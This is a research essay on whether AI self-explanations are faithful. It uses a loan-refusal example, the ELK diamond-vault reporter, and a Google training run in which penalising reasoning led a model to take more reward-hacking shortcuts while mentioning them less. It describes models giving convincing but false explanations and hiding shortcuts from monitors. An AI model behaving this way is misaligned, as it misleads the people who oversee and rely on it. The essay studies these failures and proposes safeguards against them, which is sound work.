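Nobody knows how to score the parts of a self-report that can't be checked. When Lindsey injected the concept of text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected the injection with loudness or shouting, but also called it "overly intense". Lindsey could verify that the model had detected the injection and identified the concept, but could not check the rest of the description.

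Lindsey also reversed some of the concept vectors, which produced patterns with no obvious meaning. The models still noticed some of these injections and said they were about "mirror", "water" or "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the models made up these words. A scorer can credit the models for noticing the injections but can't mark the words right or wrong, because nobody knows what the patterns mean.

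## Rewarding the account that graders expected

People can say whether they find an account convincing even when nobody can check it, and developers can use their approval as a training reward. If several accounts are correct, this reward can teach a model to give only the one graders expected.

Suppose the bank adds a third rule to the lending program, which now also refuses anyone who has spent less than six months in their current job. An applicant earns £15,000, owes £14,000 and started her job two months ago, so any one of the three rules was enough to refuse her. A language model writes explanations of the refusals. The graders know about the income limit but have not seen the other rules, and they approve explanations at these rates:

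| Account | True? | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Her income was below the limit | Yes | 0.7 |
| Her debts were above the limit | Yes | 0.2 |
| She had not been in her job long enough | Yes | 0.1 |
| Her income was too low for the size of the loan | No | 0.6 |

The program ignores the size of the loan, but many lenders consider it, so the last account sounds right. The model's expected reward depends on how often it gives each account:

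expected approval = sum of (share of the time × approval rate)

Always citing her income scores 0.7. Rotating equally through the three true accounts scores an average of (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33, so training pushes the model to cite income every time. That account is true, but it could mislead her. If she moves to a better-paid job, the program will refuse her again because she has debts and the job is new.

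A second applicant has the same debts and an equally new job, but earns £25,000. The graders know that this is above the limit, so they no longer approve of the first account. If they find the false account about loan size as convincing as before, it gets 0.6, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the two true ones. The model therefore learns to give the false account.

Developers usually also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, which softens the effect. Under the usual penalty, the best strategy is

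share of an account ∝ original share × e^(approval rate ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave the first applicant all four accounts equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up blaming her income 73 per cent of the time and giving the false account 27 per cent of the time. The two unfamiliar true accounts get less than 1 per cent between them.

These approval rates are invented. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) make a similar point in general terms in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. They note that models can give "equally valid yet distinct explanations", which people perceive differently, and argue that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful. They report no experiment measuring the size of either effect.

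### Graders see only the text

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use people's opinions of an explanation to test whether it is faithful. If people understood a model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write correct explanations for the model to learn from. This argument is too strong when researchers have planted the fact that the model has to report, but it applies to most explanations of large networks.

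Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects the program's reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Automatic graders have the same limitation. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that a reward model, a program that stands in for human graders during training, has access only to the text. If two models write the same explanation but only one reasoned that way, both get the same reward. Grading every step of the reasoning does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that were graded this way and learned to write steps that were "convincing but disconnected" from their answers.

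A model can also learn to give an acceptable reason in place of the real one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." One part of a system selects words from the review, and another part uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive. The first part has learned to select the words that people highlight. It has also learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, but people avoid giving that as a reason. It therefore predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the second part, which classifies the review as negative. The highlighted word makes this look like an innocent mistake.

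### What the system knows and what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why approval cannot separate honest answers from expected ones. Its example is an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show for each possible sequence of actions and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system has to take the swap into account, so in some sense it knows about the swap.

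The researchers then add a reporter, which uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts what the system has worked out into human terms. For example, the system might track what occupies each point in the room, and the translator would search those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

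| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training rewards a reporter for matching the person's answer. In the first two rows the person is right, so both reporters give the same answer and earn the same reward. More examples of this kind would not favor either one. In the third row the person is wrong, so only the simulator earns the reward. If people answer 1,000 training questions and get 10 wrong, the simulator can match all 1,000 answers, while the translator matches 990.

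Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training only on scenes that people can easily understand. This removes the simulator's advantage, but the two reporters still do equally well in training, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. Their argument is about what could happen in the worst case, and they do not claim to have observed it in a trained system.

Unlike the question about the diamond, the question about the loan has several correct answers, which makes things harder for the translator. A grader who rejects "her debts were above the limit" has marked a true answer wrong, and mistakes of this kind favour the simulator. The more correct accounts there are, the more likely the grader is to be unfamiliar with some of them.

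Some proposed solutions try to detect a simulator by testing whether it is easy to adapt to other tasks that involve predicting people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that this could fail because a scrambled simulator could do badly on the extra tasks and still give the answers people expect. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled version may be simpler than the translator, so a preference for simple reporters would not help. *two challenges for elk* raises a different difficulty: distinguishing a system's beliefs from the other things it represents. The vault's system might, for instance, also represent what a guard believes about the diamond.

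### An accidental penalty at Google

A small Google training run offers some evidence of what happens when a reward applies to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning as well. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

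During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

The fall of 61 per cent makes the change in openness look larger than it probably was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by 26 per cent, in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. The number it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

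In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the reward, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence, though from only two runs, that the penalty on the text made the model mention shortcuts less. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

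The run shows that penalising an account's content can change the account without improving the behaviour it describes. It does not show that graders prefer one correct explanation to another, because whether the model took a shortcut has only one right answer, and the penalty discouraged certain content without rewarding a familiar alternative. Researchers could test the loan example by training a model on decisions with several known causes and counting how often it names each cause before and after training.

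### When plausible accounts are also more faithful

Some studies find that plausibility and faithfulness rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests.

To measure faithfulness, they changed a few words in a question so that the correct answer changed. They then restored the model's original internal states one at a time, and recorded how much each one brought back the original output. They did this once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compared the two sets of effects:

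causal faithfulness = Σ(a × e) ÷ √(Σa² × Σe²)

Here, a is a state's effect on the answer, e is its effect on the explanation, and the sums run over all the states tested. If two states have effects of 3 and 1 on the answer and 6 and 2 on the explanation, the score is 1, because the effects are in the same proportion. If their effects on the explanation are instead 1 and 3, the score is 0.6.

Instruction tuning usually raised the score. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on e-SNLI's sentence pairs and from 0.24 to 0.40 on a test of common sense. GPT-4o also rated how plausible the explanations were, and models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful ones. This is evidence against the view that making explanations more convincing must make them less faithful.

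However, Yeo and colleagues urge caution because they compared so few models. A better model may both write more convincing explanations and use the same information for its answer and its explanation. Comparing models therefore doesn't show that the more convincing of two accounts from one model is more faithful. The measure also doesn't check whether an explanation is true. "Her income was below the limit" and "her income was too low for the size of the loan" both mention her income, so if only one is true, the false one could score nearly as well. GPT-4o also saw human reference explanations while rating, which may have led it to favour the expected reasons.

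The results are more mixed in *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on medical questions. Across the models, plausibility and faithfulness correlated at about 0.79 on questions about biomedical research, but only 0.37 on questions about treating pain. Gemma had the most plausible explanations on both sets, but its faithfulness was 0.65 on the research questions and 0.23 on the pain questions.

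LExT's plausibility score itself favours the expected account. Half of it is consistency, which was at least 0.96 for every model. The other half depends mainly on similarity to a single expert explanation, which the researchers multiply by

(share of the explanation's medical terms that the expert also used)^0.2

If an explanation uses four medical terms and the expert used only one of them, the multiplier is about 0.76, even if all four terms are appropriate. A correct explanation can therefore lose marks for mentioning a symptom that the expert did not.

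### Accounts that nobody can follow

It also matters what people make of an account, since one that nobody can follow explains nothing to them. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg describe explanations that are faithful but useless. In the system described earlier, one part highlights words and another decides from those words alone, so the usual definition counts the highlighted words as a faithful explanation. But the first part could highlight words near the beginning for a positive review and near the end for a negative one. The second part could then get the answer from the words' position and ignore their meaning.

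Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether the positions carried such information. For film reviews, a separate classifier given only the positions predicted one system's decisions 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other systems showed smaller effects. These results show that the information was available, though they do not prove that any system used the positions.

Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless deny that plausibility is the solution. People who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, and a system designed to persuade them serves a different goal. Graders could therefore say separately whether they can follow the account and whether they agree with it. In the loan example, the account about the applicant's job is easy to follow, even though only one grader in ten approves it. A developer who rewarded only clarity would not penalise the job account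 for being unfamiliar, but would not penalise the false account either.

### Reward correct predictions

Developers could instead reward an account for helping a reader predict what the system will do. Suppose graders read one of the accounts and then predict the decision for someone who earns £15,000, has no debts, has been in the same job for years and wants to borrow £200. The account about loan size suggests that the program will approve the loan, but the program refuses it. The true account about income leads to the right prediction. Applications that break only the rule on debts or only the rule on length of employment would test the two unfamiliar accounts fairly too.

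This remedy has some experimental support. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts have trained models with a reward of this kind, and in Li and colleagues' work on explaining features, scoring with a simulator could give credit to correct explanations that disagreed with the reference label. But the choice of test cases still matters, because if every test applicant with a low income also asks for a large loan, the true and false accounts lead to the same predictions.

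Readers also have to predict the system's output, which is different from doing their own task better. In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who rely on the system only when the highlights look sensible will make better decisions, yet every explanation is false because the highlighted text played no part in producing the answer.

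### Ask for several accounts

Asking for more than one account can make room for false accounts as well as unfamiliar ones. If the model has to give the first applicant three different accounts and earns the sum of their approval rates, it scores highest by giving the true account about income, the false one about loan size and the true one about debts. These earn 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.5, while the three true accounts earn only 1.0.

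Each account therefore needs its own check. Jacovi and Goldberg propose one for highlighted words. The system decides using the whole text, selects words that support the decision, then runs on those words alone to confirm that the decision stays the same. They point out that many different selections may pass, so the check does not favour one expected account. It can still accept a false explanation of why the words matter. For example, highlighted words describing a low income and a large loan can together lead to a refusal even though the size of the loan plays no part in it.

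Modest evidence suggests that prompting a model for varied explanations makes them more varied. In *LiTEx*, GPT-4o covered the whole range of human explanations for more sentence pairs when the prompt described different kinds of reasoning, but still for only a small share of the pairs. The experiment measured variety and did not train a model on approval.

### Choose graders with different expectations

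A mixed group of graders can reduce the advantage of a familiar account. Suppose a third of the graders expect a reason about income, a third expect one about debts and a third expect one about employment, and all three accounts are true. Each group approves the account it expects at a rate of 0.7 and the other two at 0.2 and 0.1. If each true account gets each of these rates from one group, all three average 0.33. If the false account gets 0.6 from the first group and 0.1 from each of the others, it averages 0.27, which is lower than the true accounts.

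Mixing the graders helps here because the groups are equal in size and only one of them finds the false account convincing. It would not help if all the graders believed that banks always consider the size of the loan. It also would not help with the vault, where everyone who trusts the camera would give the same wrong answer.

Research on sentence pairs shows that people offer different reasons but can also accept reasons they did not think of, as the VariErr annotators did with the newspaper preprints. Approval rates may therefore vary less than the reasons people write down. These studies did not test whether a mixed group of graders makes a trained model more faithful.

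### Hide the expected answer, or show graders more

Graders who see a reference explanation may judge other accounts by how closely they resemble it. The students who rated explanations for WikiWhy saw the human answer, as did GPT-4o in the study by Yeo and colleagues. Hiding the reference is easy, and researchers could measure the effect of seeing it by randomly showing it to half the graders. But hiding it would not remove expectations that graders already have. The graders in the loan example had no reference and still preferred the reason they knew.

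Another option is to exclude the account when calculating the reward, as Google did in its comparison run. This removes the pressure to write what graders want to read, but the reward also no longer directly encourages the model to explain itself accurately.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* takes the opposite approach and gives the reward model extra information, namely evidence about which parts of the input caused the answer. This helps the model assign more suitable rewards. In the loan example, evidence that changing the loan's size never changes the decision would let a grader reject the false account. But such evidence can be incomplete. If it came from changing one factor at a time for the first applicant, none of her three problems would appear to matter, and the grader might reject all three true accounts.

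### Keep some measures out of training

Developers can also keep at least one measure out of the reward, so that the model has no direct incentive to satisfy it. Google's run is good evidence that this is useful. Judging by the vocabulary of the reasoning, shortcuts seemed to be becoming rarer, and only separate measurements of the solutions showed that they were becoming more common.

A separate measure helps most when it depends on something other than the text, such as the effect of changing an input. LExT combines its plausibility and faithfulness scores as

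2 × plausibility × faithfulness ÷ (plausibility + faithfulness)

which penalises a large gap between them. But a developer who used this formula as a reward would be training on both scores and would need a third measure to check the result. FaithMATE, the experiment that trained models on one test of faithfulness and measured them on others, offers some encouragement here, since the other tests usually improved a little as well.

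Keeping a measure out of the reward only partly protects it, because developers can still select for a high score. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one that scores best, some of that version's apparent advantage may be luck. They can check by testing it on new cases, including some in which the familiar explanation is false.
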